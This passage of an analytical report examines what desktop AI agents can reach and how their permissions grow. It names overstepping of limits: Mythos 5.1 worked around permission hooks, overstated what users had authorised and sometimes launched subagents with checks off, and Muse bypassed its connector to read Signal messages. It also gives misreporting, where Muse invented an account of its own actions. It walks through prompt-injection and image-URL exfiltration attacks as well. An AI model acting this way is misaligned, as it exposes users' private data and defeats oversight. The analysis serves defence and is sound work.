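The archive also contains messages from other people. Paul Walsh, a security specialist, told Fortune that the plugin can work like spyware for people who rely on private communication, because nobody at the other end learns that an AI has access. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout called the word "a little too strong", since the feature is off until the user turns it on. Richardson is right about the Mac's owner, but a friend who sent the owner a private message in 2019 never had that choice.

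Neither of them claims that ChatGPT breaks Apple's encryption. End-to-end encryption protects a message between two devices, but the Mac has to decrypt the message before anyone can read it there, and the plugin reads that decrypted copy.

Authentication codes may be the most important texts for the action surface. Proton lists them among the things that messages contain. If the user's phone forwards its texts to the Mac, an agent with the Messages plugin may be able to read the code that a bank sends before a payment to a new recipient.

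### Standing approval to send

By default, ChatGPT sends a message only after the user approves its text and recipients. iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026) lists the two approval options in OpenAI's guide, "Allow once" and "Always allow sending to this chat". OpenAI warns that the second removes the final review before a message is sent and advises users to choose it only if they accept the risk.

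This standing approval is narrower than the "Always Allow" that Li and colleagues criticize, because it covers one conversation and not every possible recipient, but it does not limit what ChatGPT can send. Suppose a user always allows messages to a group chat with neighbors and then asks ChatGPT to reply to a question there. If a neighbor's message contains an injected instruction, ChatGPT might reply with something from the user's conversation with a doctor, and everyone in the group would receive it before the user had seen it.

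OECD's *ChatGPT Integration on Mac Sends iMessages Without User Consent* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, attributes a more serious problem to the plugin, a security flaw that lets ChatGPT send messages without approval. The entry's summary is labeled "AI generated", and OpenAI's guide, as iClarified reports it, describes nearly the opposite problem. When a task runs with approval prompts turned off, Messages may be unable to show the confirmation it needs to send. OpenAI suggests turning approvals back on. The user has to choose each of the documented ways to send without a review, and the entry is weak evidence that any other way exists.

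Anthropic offers a comparable plugin for Claude Code. It reads the same database and sends replies through AppleScript, Apple's language for automating apps, but it also lets chosen contacts text the assistant. Users can change the list of chosen contacts only through a terminal command, so an incoming message can't add its own sender, even if it misleads the model. During setup, however, the user gives Full Disk Access to the whole terminal.

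Someone who stops using ChatGPT's plugin may have several permissions to revoke. Standing approvals are listed in ChatGPT's settings under "Computer use", where the user can remove each chat from the list. Full Disk Access is a macOS setting, and uninstalling the plugin doesn't turn it off for the ChatGPT app.

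## What can an agent do by combining its tools?

An agent can combine its tools to do things that no single tool allows, such as reading a tax return with one and publishing it with another. Text from every tool also goes into one prompt, so a stranger who controls what one tool returns may be able to influence how the agent uses the others.

### The lethal trifecta

The best-known warning about combined tools comes from Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", advises users never to give an agent all three of these properties:

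- Access to private data
- Exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have influenced
- A way to communicate externally that could carry data out (an exit channel)

When an agent can access private data, read content that an attacker can write, and send data out, the attacker can plant an instruction that makes it fetch something private and send it to them. If any one of these abilities is missing, this kind of theft fails.

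An email account can supply all three, because anyone can write to an inbox, most inboxes are full of private messages, and a mail tool can usually send. In Willison's example, a friendly note asks the assistant to forward its user's password-reset emails to a stranger and then delete them. GitHub's official MCP server had the same weakness in 2025. It could read private code projects as well as public bug reports, which any attacker could file, and it could publish proposed changes that contained the private material.

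Vendors promptly fixed almost all the cases Willison had collected, usually by closing the channel through which data could leave. Users who combine tools themselves can't count on such a fix. If someone connects a mail server from one developer and a web tool from another, the developers may not know that their tools are being used together.

### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* turned the warning into a design rule. An agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy inputs (A), access to sensitive systems or private data (B), and changing state or communicating externally (C). If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to approve what the agent does. Meta intends the rule to apply until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

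"Changing state" means changing something outside the conversation, such as a file or a booking. Including it makes the Rule of Two broader than the trifecta. If a web page tricks an agent into erasing a folder of contracts, the trifecta doesn't cover the attack, because no data leaves the computer. The Rule of Two does, because the agent read a hostile page, had access to something sensitive and changed it.

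The advice differs too. Willison tells users to avoid the combination altogether and distrusts products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which would be a failing grade in web security. Meta is writing for developers, and shows how they could build three imaginary agents:

| Agent | Properties it has | How the developer limits the remaining one |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | A and B | A person confirms each booking or payment, and the agent can't visit web addresses it composed itself |
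| Web research assistant | A and C | The browser runs in a sandbox with no signed-in sessions |
| Coding agent inside a company | B and C | A filter admits data according to who wrote it |

An agent can also switch from one pair to another during a session, but the order matters. In Meta's example, the agent first browses the web without access to internal systems. It then gains that access and permanently loses its ability to communicate. Any instruction it picked up on the web is still in the prompt, but the agent can no longer send data out. If the order were reversed, private data would already be in the prompt when the agent opened a hostile page.

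Most desktop agents would need supervision from the start under this rule, because a shell with network access in the user's home folder already has all three properties. Evoke Security (2025), a company blog, objects that human approval shifts the burden to the user, "which we know fails". Meta itself mentions users who confirm warnings blindly. But some approvals are harder than others, and few people can tell what a long shell command will do, though most can check that an email draft is going to the right person.

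Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram of the rule that labels every pair of properties "Safe". That label is too strong, because Meta itself says that following the rule doesn't protect against an agent's mistakes or excessive privileges. The Antigravity agent that erased a drive, for instance, was carrying out its user's harmless request. Whether the pair of A and C is safe also depends on what a developer counts as sensitive. If only confidential data counts, an injected instruction could still make the agent post insults from the user's account.

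### Counting the routes to a leak

Simple arithmetic shows how fast combinations grow. Let *u* be the number of sources of untrusted text, *p* the number of private stores and *e* the number of exit channels. A route from an injected instruction to a leak uses one of each, so the number of routes is at most:

u × p × e

Suppose an agent has two sources (web pages and downloaded documents), two stores it can open (a tax folder and a photo library) and one exit channel (web requests). It has 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 routes. If the user then connects an email account, which is a source, a store and an exit channel, the count rises to 3 × 3 × 2 = 18.

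Only one of the 14 new routes uses email alone. In that route, a message makes the agent send out the contents of the inbox. The other 13 combine email with something the agent already had. For example, a web page could make the agent email the tax folder to a stranger. Someone who reviewed only the mail connector would miss these 13 routes.

The same arithmetic shows what removing access achieves:

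| Change to the agent with email | u | p | e | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Remove the photo library | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Turn off sending email | 3 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Turn off sending email and all web access | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The last row is the trifecta in numbers: if any factor is zero, so is the product.

The true number may be lower than the product. Some sources, stores and exits may not be available in the same session, and the agent may have no memory linking one session to the next. Some exits may also be unsuitable for data from some stores. For example, a channel for short text messages is poorly suited to stealing photos. A harness may also block some combinations.

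The count also depends on how finely someone divides the list. Splitting the tax folder into ten yearly folders would raise the count without making the agent any more dangerous. The count is therefore useful for comparing two versions of one setup, but not lists drawn up by different people. It also gives every route the same weight, whether the store holds holiday photos or passwords.

Routes that cause damage without leaking data need a separate count. An injected instruction to delete files or pay a stranger requires only a source and a harmful operation, so *u* sources and *d* such operations add as many as *u* × *d* routes, or 15 more with three sources and five operations. The agent can also cause this damage by its own mistake, without a hostile source.

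### An exit channel in the display

The product is an upper bound only if the list is complete, and exit channels are easy to miss. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14898* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes one in the Codex desktop app for Mac. The app displayed pictures from web addresses that appeared in the model's replies, and an attacker could have exploited this as follows:

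1. The attacker plants an instruction in something Codex will read, such as a result from a connected tool.
2. The model follows the instruction and writes an image address that contains a secret, such as an API key.
3. The app automatically requests the image from that address in order to display it.
4. The attacker's server receives the request and, with it, the secret.

The model doesn't call a tool to send the data, so an approval prompt on tool calls wouldn't stop the leak. The user doesn't have to click anything either. In the example without email, this overlooked channel would raise the number of routes from 4 to 8. Willison had warned in 2025 that loading an image, or even offering the user a link to click, can pass stolen information to an attacker.

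### From a folder to a database

The figures so far cover only what the agent can reach directly. It may reach much more by using what it finds. One way to work this out is to draw a graph in which each resource, credential and account is a point. An arrow leads from one point to another if access to the first gives access to the second:

folder → token → cloud account → database

For example, a user might let a coding agent open a project folder where a settings file contains an API token for the company's cloud account. Anyone with that token can delete the company's customer database, so access to the folder also gives the agent a way to do so.

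To find everything the agent can reach, one starts with what the user granted and keeps adding every point one arrow away until nothing new appears. If the graph shows every possible connection, the result corresponds to TA, Miller's upper bound based on connections alone. Some arrows may not work in practice. The token may have expired or be read-only, and the agent needs a network connection to use it. Deleting the token removes this path, but another may remain, because the provider's command-line tool may have saved its own login.

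A path of single arrows can also be misleading when a step needs two things at once. For example, a bank may require both a password and a texted code to log in. An agent that can read a password file and the user's text messages may have both, even though neither permission looks like access to a bank.

Indirect reach also increases the number of routes. Suppose the tax folder in the four-route example contains the cloud token. The database is then another private store, and the cloud account, which can publish files, is another exit channel. The agent now has 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 routes, although the user hasn't granted it any new access.

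### Credentials an agent finds

Willison, in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes an attack that uses credentials in this way. PromptArmor, a security company, tested Google's Antigravity with a web page that looked like a guide to integrating some software. The page contained an instruction in type one pixel high. The Gemini model in Antigravity followed it, collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, and had a browser subagent send them to a malicious site.

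PromptArmor's staged attack shows that the product could be made to leak credentials, but it isn't evidence that anyone has stolen them from a real user. The attack stopped once the credentials had left the computer. A criminal would then log in with them from another machine, where the harness's sandbox and approval prompts have no effect. Deleting the local copies wouldn't help, so the victim would have to revoke the stolen keys.

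An agent might also use a credential it finds even when no attacker is involved. If its own login lacks the permissions to finish a job, it could continue with a more powerful key from a nearby file. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's September 2026 system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model), describes related behavior. To finish tasks, Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around broken permission hooks, including by overstating what the user had authorized. In rare cases, fewer than 0.01%, it launched subagents with permission checks turned off.

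OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give access to a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorized. The cloud provider in the example could refuse a request to delete the database only if it had a rule about deletion or if the token had narrower rights.

### How other software can borrow an agent's permissions

An agent can use what it finds to reach other systems. It can also expose the user's data to other software. On a Mac, privacy permissions apply to individual apps, so malware without Full Disk Access can try to get an app that has it to access files on the malware's behalf. An app used this way is called a confused deputy. ChatGPT's Mac app had a flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-100754, until OpenAI fixed it on September 25, 2026.

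Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Mac App Flaw Could Have Let Malware Take Over the App* (2026), which summarizes reporting by WIRED, explains the flaw. The app's components send one another requests. Before acting on a request, a component confirms that the request came from OpenAI's software by checking the digital signatures of the program that made it, the program that started that program, and the one that started the second.

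Patrick Wardle, a researcher at the Objective-See Foundation, found that one of the trusted components would run an outside script. Malware could make all three signatures look right by starting that component several times in a row. The signatures were genuine but identified only who had made the component, not who had written the script it was running.

Malware could then read the app's chat logs and make ChatGPT run commands or open a browser. Loupia (2026) adds in the French news report *Une faille de ChatGPT sur Mac exposait vos conversations et vos sessions* that the malware could use the browser's signed-in sessions. Antipov (2026) writes in the Russian news report *В ChatGPT для macOS нашли способ выполнять код внутри доверенного процесса* that it could potentially use any access the user had already given the app.

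The attacker needed to have code running on the Mac already, so the flaw could not be used to break in remotely. Such code can normally read many of the user's files without ChatGPT's help, so the extra access it gained from the flaw depended on the app's permissions. The flaw would mainly have exposed chat logs if the user only chatted, but it might have exposed years of mail and texts if they had turned on Full Disk Access to use the Messages plugin. Antipov reports no signs of real attacks and says the flaw is fixed in version 26.924.20706.

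Wardle told WIRED that agents are like a building manager with the keys to every room. Similar flaws have affected other assistants. The Hacker News' *One Hidden Meta Muse Setting Could Let Attackers Turn the AI Assistant* (2026) describes how malware running as the user could reroute dictation in Meta's Muse, inject instructions and steal the session token. With this flaw, dictation belonged among the sources of untrusted text in the route count, though a user would hardly think of their own dictation that way. Meta has since fixed the dictation flaw.

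INCIBE's *CVE-2026-11326* (2026) explains that early versions of Atlas, OpenAI's former browser, offered privileged browser functions to every site under openai.com, including a discussion forum. An attacker who exploited a separate flaw in the forum could have used those functions to access browsing history and open or close tabs, without needing malware on the computer. To fix this, OpenAI limited the functions to sites under chatgpt.com.

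### How often prompt injection succeeds

A planted instruction has no effect if the model ignores it, and in Anthropic's tests the success rates of planted instructions fell steeply during 2026. The figures below come from two secondary accounts of Anthropic's system cards. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary, covers the card for Claude Mythos Preview, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* covers the later card for Claude Opus 5.

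| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Computer use, one attempt | 17.8% to 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Computer use, one attempt | 12.0% to 14.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Computer use, one attempt | About 0.4% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Browser use without added safeguards, 148 scenarios | 0.68% (one scenario) |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser use, 129 scenarios | 0% |
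| Claude Opus 4.8 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | The same Gray Swan test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |

The ranges reflect whether the model used extended thinking, a mode in which it reasons longer before acting. Not all the rows are comparable, because the tasks, attacks and numbers of attempts differ. Between the two Gray Swan rows, which are comparable, the rate falls by nearly two-thirds from one model to the next.

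Resistance to prompt injection during computer use seems to have kept improving after Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that Opus 5's largest safety gains as an agent over Opus 4.8 were in resisting injections during coding, computer use and browser use. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* reports a further improvement in September.

A score of zero in 129 scenarios doesn't establish that the true rate is zero. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. The sample isn't random, because testers choose attacks they know about, and a criminal can keep looking for others after the model's release.

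*Prompt Injection Robustness* reports that attacks on Mythos Preview in the ART benchmark succeeded 0.6% of the time on one attempt and 4.8% of the time within 100 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 0.6% chance of success, about 45% of targets would have been compromised within 100 attempts. The much lower result suggests that a few targets are weak and most resist however often an attacker tries. Other companies' models did far worse in the same test. The success rate within 100 attempts was as high as 75.6% for Google's Gemini models of the time.

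These rates are low for one careful user with a recent model, but they are less reassuring when an attacker can write to everybody. If one agent in a thousand obeyed a malicious email, sending it to a million people whose agents read their mail would produce a thousand successes. Each of those agents could then use every private store and exit channel its owner had connected, so the harm to any one victim would depend on the action surface, however rarely the attack worked.

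## How does the surface grow after the first permission?

An agent's action surface can grow without any new permission, because most permissions cover something that changes, such as an app, a folder or an account. The agent can use functions later added to the app and reach files later added to the folder. A better model can also do more with the same app or folder.

### From chat to action

Anthropic released screen control in public beta on October 22, 2024 (*Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku*, 2024). Screen control let a model reach programs that nobody had connected to it through a dedicated tool.

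In 2025, browser agents extended the action surface to the user's online accounts. Anthropic announced a pilot of Claude in Chrome on August 25 and had opened the extension to every paid plan by December 18. A developer could try computer use on an empty virtual machine, but the extension works with the user's existing logins, according to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*.

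Desktop assistants for ordinary office work arrived in 2026. Cowork, released for Macs on January 12, gave people who don't program an agent that could use their local files and MCP servers. On March 23, Anthropic added control of the other apps on the user's desktop. OpenAI's *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) announced a similar addition to its coding agent, Codex, on April 16. On July 9, OpenAI released ChatGPT Work, a single agent for general work that could use local files, desktop apps, a built-in browser and connected accounts. By then, more than 5 million people used Codex every week, and more than 1 million used it for work outside software development, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026).

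### What people install

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, looked for evidence of which abilities people adopt, since product announcements don't show this. It covered 177,436 tools from 19,388 public MCP servers, created between November 2024 and February 2026. A language model sorted the tools by their direct effect. Fourteen people checked 100 tools each and agreed with the model's labels 81% of the time.

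| Type | What the tool does | Example | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Reads or fetches data | Searching for event tickets | 50.6% | 31.7% |
| Reasoning | Analyzes data or ideas | Working through a biomedical question | 13.4% | 3.3% |
| Action | Changes something outside the agent | Sending cryptocurrency | 36.0% | 64.8% |

Over the 16 months, action tools' share of monthly downloads rose from 27% to 65%. Tools for operating a browser or a whole computer drove much of the rise. General-purpose tools of this kind, which aren't tied to one service, went from 41% to 50% of downloads. Servers that can make payments were still a small group, but their number grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

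These figures measure installations, and a download doesn't show that an agent ever called the tool. Stein had download data for only 3,854 of the servers. The data also leaves out remote servers and the ready-made connectors in products like Claude, so it mostly describes developers. Stein counted each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server has nine action tools and one read tool, each installation adds nine to the action count, even if the user only reads with it.

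Stein recorded each server's tools only once, in October 2025 for older servers and February 2026 for newer ones. The 27% for November 2024 is therefore based on tool lists recorded up to 11 months after the downloads. For the same reason, the study can detect people choosing different servers, but not a server gaining tools after installation.

A later count by the company Island found 475,865 tools (Mitchell, 2026, *Island flags security concerns in nearly half of MCP servers*). Island scanned server builds and used a different method, so comparing the two totals doesn't give a growth rate.

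### An update to an app already in use

On September 16, 2026, Anthropic began removing the need for Pro and Max users to choose between chatting with Claude and starting a task in Cowork. Under the change, every conversation starts as a chat, and Claude uses Cowork's abilities when a task needs them, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork*. Users keep their existing connectors and skills, and they still choose which folders Claude may work in. But they no longer have to open a separate agent, a step that made it clear that Claude could act.

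OpenAI instead used an update to turn the Codex app into the new ChatGPT desktop app, and renamed the old chat app ChatGPT Classic. People who kept the old app still had a chat app, but anyone who downloaded "ChatGPT" afterward got an agent. The agent's reach also depends on the device. ChatGPT Work runs in the cloud on the web and on phones, while the desktop version can also use local files and apps with the user's permission, according to an OpenAI clarification quoted by Willison (2026).

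An update can also combine tools from separate products. Claude in Chrome's side panel became a Cowork session, so the user's connectors now work there too. By the previous section's route count, a browser agent with one source of untrusted text, one private store and one exit channel has 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 route to a leak. A separate chat with mail and file connectors might have two sources, two stores and one exit, or 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 routes. Combining them in one session raises the maximum number of routes from 5 to 3 × 3 × 2 = 18, although the user has connected nothing new.

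A connector that could only read can later gain the ability to act. In August 2026, Claude became able to send email in Gmail and manage files in Google Drive, according to Android Authority's *Claude Cowork will now remember your conversations with chat* (2026). Such a change can require new approval. When Anthropic added tools for sending mail and editing files to its Microsoft 365 connector in July, a company's Microsoft administrator had to consent to the wider permissions, and a Claude administrator had to turn the tools on. Employees who had connected the older, read-only version didn't get the new abilities automatically.

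### A grant that outlasts its task

If a user signs in to a supplier's site in Cowork's built-in browser so that Claude can download one invoice, later tasks can also access that account for as long as the login lasts. Ending the login after each task would avoid that risk, but the user would have to type a password every time.

Cowork is stricter by default on Team and Enterprise plans, where connector tools that can write need new approval in each task, according to *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a guide from Harmonic Security, which sells help with securing Claude. This default overrides any "always allow" choices that employees saved earlier. That limits what the agent can change under an old grant, but it can still read whatever the connector gives it access to.

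### Roles that take in new features

A company administrator can approve features before they launch. On Anthropic's Enterprise plan, administrators build roles from a list of capabilities and assign those roles to groups of employees. Anthropic's *Manage custom roles on Enterprise plans* says that roles with the "All capabilities" setting include betas and research previews and "pick up new capabilities automatically as they launch".

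The list of capabilities is growing quickly. Harmonic counted 19 in September 2026, up from 14 in an earlier version of its guide, and Anthropic's page now lists 31. Some additions are only separate switches for things employees could already do. Others extend Claude's reach. For example, a beta feature lets employees add Claude to meetings, and a further capability covers meetings that include outside guests. A role created with "All capabilities" before that feature existed now includes both.

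Choosing capabilities one by one doesn't always prevent this. The "Computer access" capability lets scheduled tasks, the website and the phone app use the files, apps and browser on an employee's computer. If it is on for the organization, Anthropic has also turned it on in custom roles that include ordinary chat, so that employees keep their existing access. An administrator who wants to give employees less access has to switch it off.

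Roles also add up. An employee in two groups gets everything that either group's role allows, so adding a stricter role doesn't remove any access.

No role can grant a feature that the organization has turned off, but the defaults for the organization's settings can change. On September 10, 2026, Claude in Chrome became on by default for Enterprise customers who hadn't already disabled it, according to Harmonic Security. The same change applied to Cowork's built-in browser, and users got no notice of it. In a company that had left the setting alone and used "All capabilities" roles, employees could start using an agent in Chrome without anyone at the company deciding to allow it.

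### Directing the desktop from a phone

Dispatch, a Cowork feature, lets a user message Claude from a phone and have it work on their desktop computer. Claude can use the files, connectors and plugins the user has already set up in Cowork. Anthropic's *Assign tasks from anywhere in Claude Cowork* says these include things the user can't open on the phone. Claude can also operate desktop apps through computer use.

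Claude can reach the same files and accounts on the desktop as before, but it can now also take instructions from a phone. Someone who picks up the unlocked phone may be able to get Claude to search a folder stored only on the home computer. Anthropic warns that a manipulated instruction or a phishing link could "cascade into actions that are difficult or impossible to undo". The computer has to be awake with the Claude app open, so shutting down the computer closes this route.

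Dispatch splits a request into tasks and runs them in the background, so the user doesn't watch each step. It forwards any permission prompts to the user. If nobody answers a prompt within ten minutes, Anthropic's software denies permission and the task continues without that action.

If Dispatch starts a coding task in a folder that Cowork can reach, the task ignores the Claude Code settings stored there, because an earlier Cowork task could have changed them. This prevents one task from loosening the rules for the next, but it also means that any permission rules the user wrote there to restrict Claude Code don't apply.

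Anthropic's documentation lists Dispatch only for its Pro, Max and Ultra plans, but Harmonic found it on a Team plan on September 10, 2026. A company that relied on the documentation could have left Dispatch out of its list of what employees' agents can do.

### Tasks that run unattended

Cowork gained scheduled tasks on February 25, 2026. Since July 7, these tasks have been able to run in the cloud even when all of the user's devices are offline. A user who schedules a task for every weekday makes one decision, and the task runs about 260 times a year.

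Events can also start ChatGPT's Scheduled Tasks. In one of OpenAI's examples, ChatGPT updates a presentation whenever new feedback arrives by email. On the desktop, a scheduled task can include computer use. Event triggers give outsiders some influence over when the agent runs, because their emails can start it. If an email contains a prompt injection, the same message that starts the agent could also misdirect it, perhaps while the user is asleep.

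A hidden instruction can also remain in a source that a scheduled task reads, and Harmonic warns that it could run silently and repeatedly. According to the guide, Anthropic advises against using scheduled tasks for sensitive data or consequential actions. Administrators on Enterprise plans can turn off scheduled tasks for specific roles.

### New data under an old permission

Anthropic suggests using Cowork for a first review of every contract in a folder of incoming agreements. The permission covers the folder, so it also covers any contract added later, however confidential. Each new contract gives Cowork access to more private data and more text written by another company.

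Connected accounts also accumulate data after the user grants access. On November 5, 2026, Anthropic began offering US subscribers on some plans Personal Finance, a feature that links Claude to their bank, credit card, loan and investment accounts. A person who links a card to ask about grocery spending also lets Claude see any later payment to a divorce lawyer.

An agent can also gain access to a user's conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* describes an August 2026 update that lets Cowork use what people tell Claude in chat. The setting is on by default for consumer plans. Topics such as health stay out of memory unless the user chooses to include them, but a remark about a job search could now be available to the agent that drafts the user's work emails.

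### Why a better model gets more from the same grants

A permission allows an action, but the model still has to be able to carry it out. An agent might have access to a folder containing a cloud token and, after a year, still not have managed to use the token. A more capable model could recognize what the token opens, find the right command and recover when the first attempt fails. No connection has changed, so TA, Miller's upper bound, stays the same, but the agent can achieve more of what lies within it.

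Small gains in reliability have a large effect on long tasks. If a task has 50 steps and every one must succeed, a 3.7% error rate per step gives a success rate of about 15%. Cutting the error rate to 0.3% raises it to about 86%. This model is simplified, since real agents can correct some mistakes. Still, both results are close to measured scores on the OSWorld benchmark.

In October 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 14.9% of OSWorld's tasks using screenshots, while people completed roughly 70% to 75% (The Stack, 2024). By August 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark (Yutori, *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, 2026). It worked through the screen, without the accessibility tree or a separate way to run code, so those channels don't explain the gain. The corrections make the comparison inexact, but they are unlikely to account for most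 of the 71-point difference.

Agents have also become faster. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in simulations on the newer OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. With the same permissions, the newer model could attempt nearly twice as many tasks in an hour, leaving a person less time to notice a mistake.

Scores on OSWorld 2.0 depend heavily on whether partly finished tasks earn credit. Steel.dev, which collects the results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit but 41.7% under strict scoring, on a modified version of the test. Partial success can be worse for a user's files than failure at the start. If an agent gets stuck after moving half the documents in a folder, someone has to work out which ones it moved.

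## Why do users misjudge what they have granted?

A permission screen usually names a switch without explaining its effects, so users work them out from a mental model, their picture of what the system can do. For example, someone who turns off an agent's Messages connector may assume the connector is the only route to their messages. They are wrong if the agent can also open the message database or read the screen. People also make the opposite mistake and believe an agent has reached something it hasn't.

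### The dispute over Muse and Apple Messages

Meta released Muse, a personal agent, in September 2026. Late that month, Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine *Inc.*, wrote that Muse had accessed his Apple Messages database and uploaded it without permission. According to Heer, Aten said he "had explicitly declined to connect Messages" but later found Messages turned on in Muse's settings.

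Meta denied that Muse had read the messages without consent. Andy Stone, its vice president of communications, said two separate settings had to be on. One was Full Disk Access, the macOS permission that gives an app access to almost all of a user's stored data. The other was the Messages connector inside Muse.

Two developers tested parts of this account. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) describes adding code to the Mac app Micro.blog to try to open the Messages database. Micro.blog, like Muse, runs outside Apple's app sandbox, but macOS still blocked the attempt because the app didn't have Full Disk Access. Reece then tried to have the app control another program that had that access, such as Terminal. macOS then showed another prompt, which Reece thinks Aten would have noticed.

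Jeff Johnson, the other developer, tried to reproduce the circumstances Aten's articles described and concluded that if Muse uploaded the database, Aten must have given it Full Disk Access at some point: "There's no other plausible explanation."

These tests are good evidence about the macOS setting, but they don't establish what happened with the connector. macOS enforces Full Disk Access, while Meta's software enforces the connector setting. Once an app has Full Disk Access, macOS lets it open the database whether the connector is on or off. Aten may therefore have granted the macOS permission and declined the connector, in which case only Meta's software could have kept Muse from reading his messages.

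Several points remain unestablished:

- When Aten granted Full Disk Access, if he did, and what he thought it was for.
- How the connector came to be on. Aten may have turned it on by accident, or Muse may have done so through a fault or a default.
- Whether Muse could still read messages after Aten turned Full Disk Access off. Heer thinks Aten's second article suggests this, though Aten doesn't say so explicitly. It could mean that macOS has a security problem, or Muse may have been using text it had copied earlier.
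- Whether the text came from the database at all.

Asking Muse didn't help. Its first explanation was that it had read Aten's notifications, but Reece considers this a clear hallucination, meaning that the model made it up. A language model generates an account of its own actions the same way it generates any other text, so the account can be fluent and false. A log of the agent's tool calls would be better evidence.

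### How Muse read Signal messages

In November, a Reuters investigation found that Muse could read messages without using a connector. In *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, Paul (2026) reviewed more than two dozen posts in which Meta employees described things Muse had done that they hadn't wanted. One employee was using Muse on her own phone when it reminded her to answer her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She wrote that she "definitely did not grant it access to other apps".

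Reuters worked with staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI's effects on society, to reproduce what she had seen. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on several kinds of device. On an Android phone and an Apple laptop, Muse bypassed Meta's connector tool and got the text using permissions it had received during setup. *'An extreme privacy violation'* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that the same requests failed on an iPhone.

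Muse therefore had at least two working routes to private messages, besides the disputed one:

| Route | Permission it needs | Evidence that Muse used it |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications on Android | Notification access | The Signal test |
| The screen of a Mac | Accessibility and Screen Recording | The Signal test |
| The Apple Messages database on a Mac | Full Disk Access and, according to Meta, the Messages connector | Aten's account, which Meta disputes |

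Meta replied that Muse can use other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. According to the company's description, quoted in *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'* (Ma, 2026), Android users must opt in to notification access, which any app can request. Mac users must allow Accessibility and Screen Recording, then confirm the choice on a settings screen.

This seems to contradict another Meta employee, who found that Muse had notification access on Android by default. Meta says its staff use different versions of Muse from the public, which may explain the difference. A user may also tap through the Android permission during setup and later remember it as part of installing the app. In that case, the employee could have opted in, as Meta says, and still be right that she never knowingly let Muse read Signal.

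The Mac test is also relevant to Aten's case. If Muse had Accessibility and Screen Recording, it could have read any Apple messages visible on his screen without Full Disk Access or the connector. Johnson's conclusion doesn't rule this out, because it concerns an upload of the database. But the Signal test used a different messaging app, and it doesn't show that Muse read Aten's screen.

Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta lets users separate reading from writing in the services they connect, and limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period. A component called Sentinel decides whether to allow an action, block it or ask the user. The settings didn't describe everything Muse could do in the Signal tests, where the text arrived through the phone's notifications and the laptop's screen, but someone who had set them up carefully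 would have had good reason to believe they did.

### Alarm over access that was normal or imaginary

In July 2026, a user was alarmed to find that ChatGPT's Mac app listed the paths of local files, which give each file's name and the folders that contain it. Other people replied that ordinary apps can do this too.

A Mac app outside Apple's sandbox can list any folder that the user's account can open, except protected folders such as Documents. A user who doesn't expect this has misunderstood the app's normal access. A list of paths doesn't show that the app opened the files or sent their contents anywhere, although a name like `divorce-settlement.pdf` reveals something private by itself.

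The user had still correctly noticed that a desktop app has many rights nobody gave it for a particular task. Those rights matter more in an agent than in a calculator app. But anyone who treats the listing as a break-in will look for a fault in ChatGPT, even though removing ChatGPT would leave every other unsandboxed app with the same access.

Users can also believe an agent has access that it doesn't have. Another Meta employee was chatting with Muse about tides and fishing weather when it added balances for a Capital One and a Charles Schwab account. The employee had never discussed banking with Muse and feared that it was sending him someone else's details. A member of Meta's Superintelligence team explained that built-in prompts push Muse to start conversations between sessions, and that it seemed to be hallucinating in response to them.

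Ma describes the out-of-context messages as confirmed hallucinations, but Paul says Reuters couldn't establish whether the balances were invented or belonged to other people. The public explanation comes from Meta, which can examine its own records but also has an interest in the answer. The employee couldn't tell from the message whether the $2,722.58 balance was real or invented.

### What earlier research on phones found

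Researchers studied the same problem on phones long before desktop agents existed. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 Android users online and observed and interviewed another 25 in a laboratory. At the time, Android showed a list of permissions before installing an app, and the user had to accept the whole list or not install the app.

In each group, 17% of people paid attention to the permissions during installation. Only 3% of the online group correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. The researchers concluded that the warnings didn't help most people make good decisions, but found that a notable minority were aware of them and understood them reasonably well.

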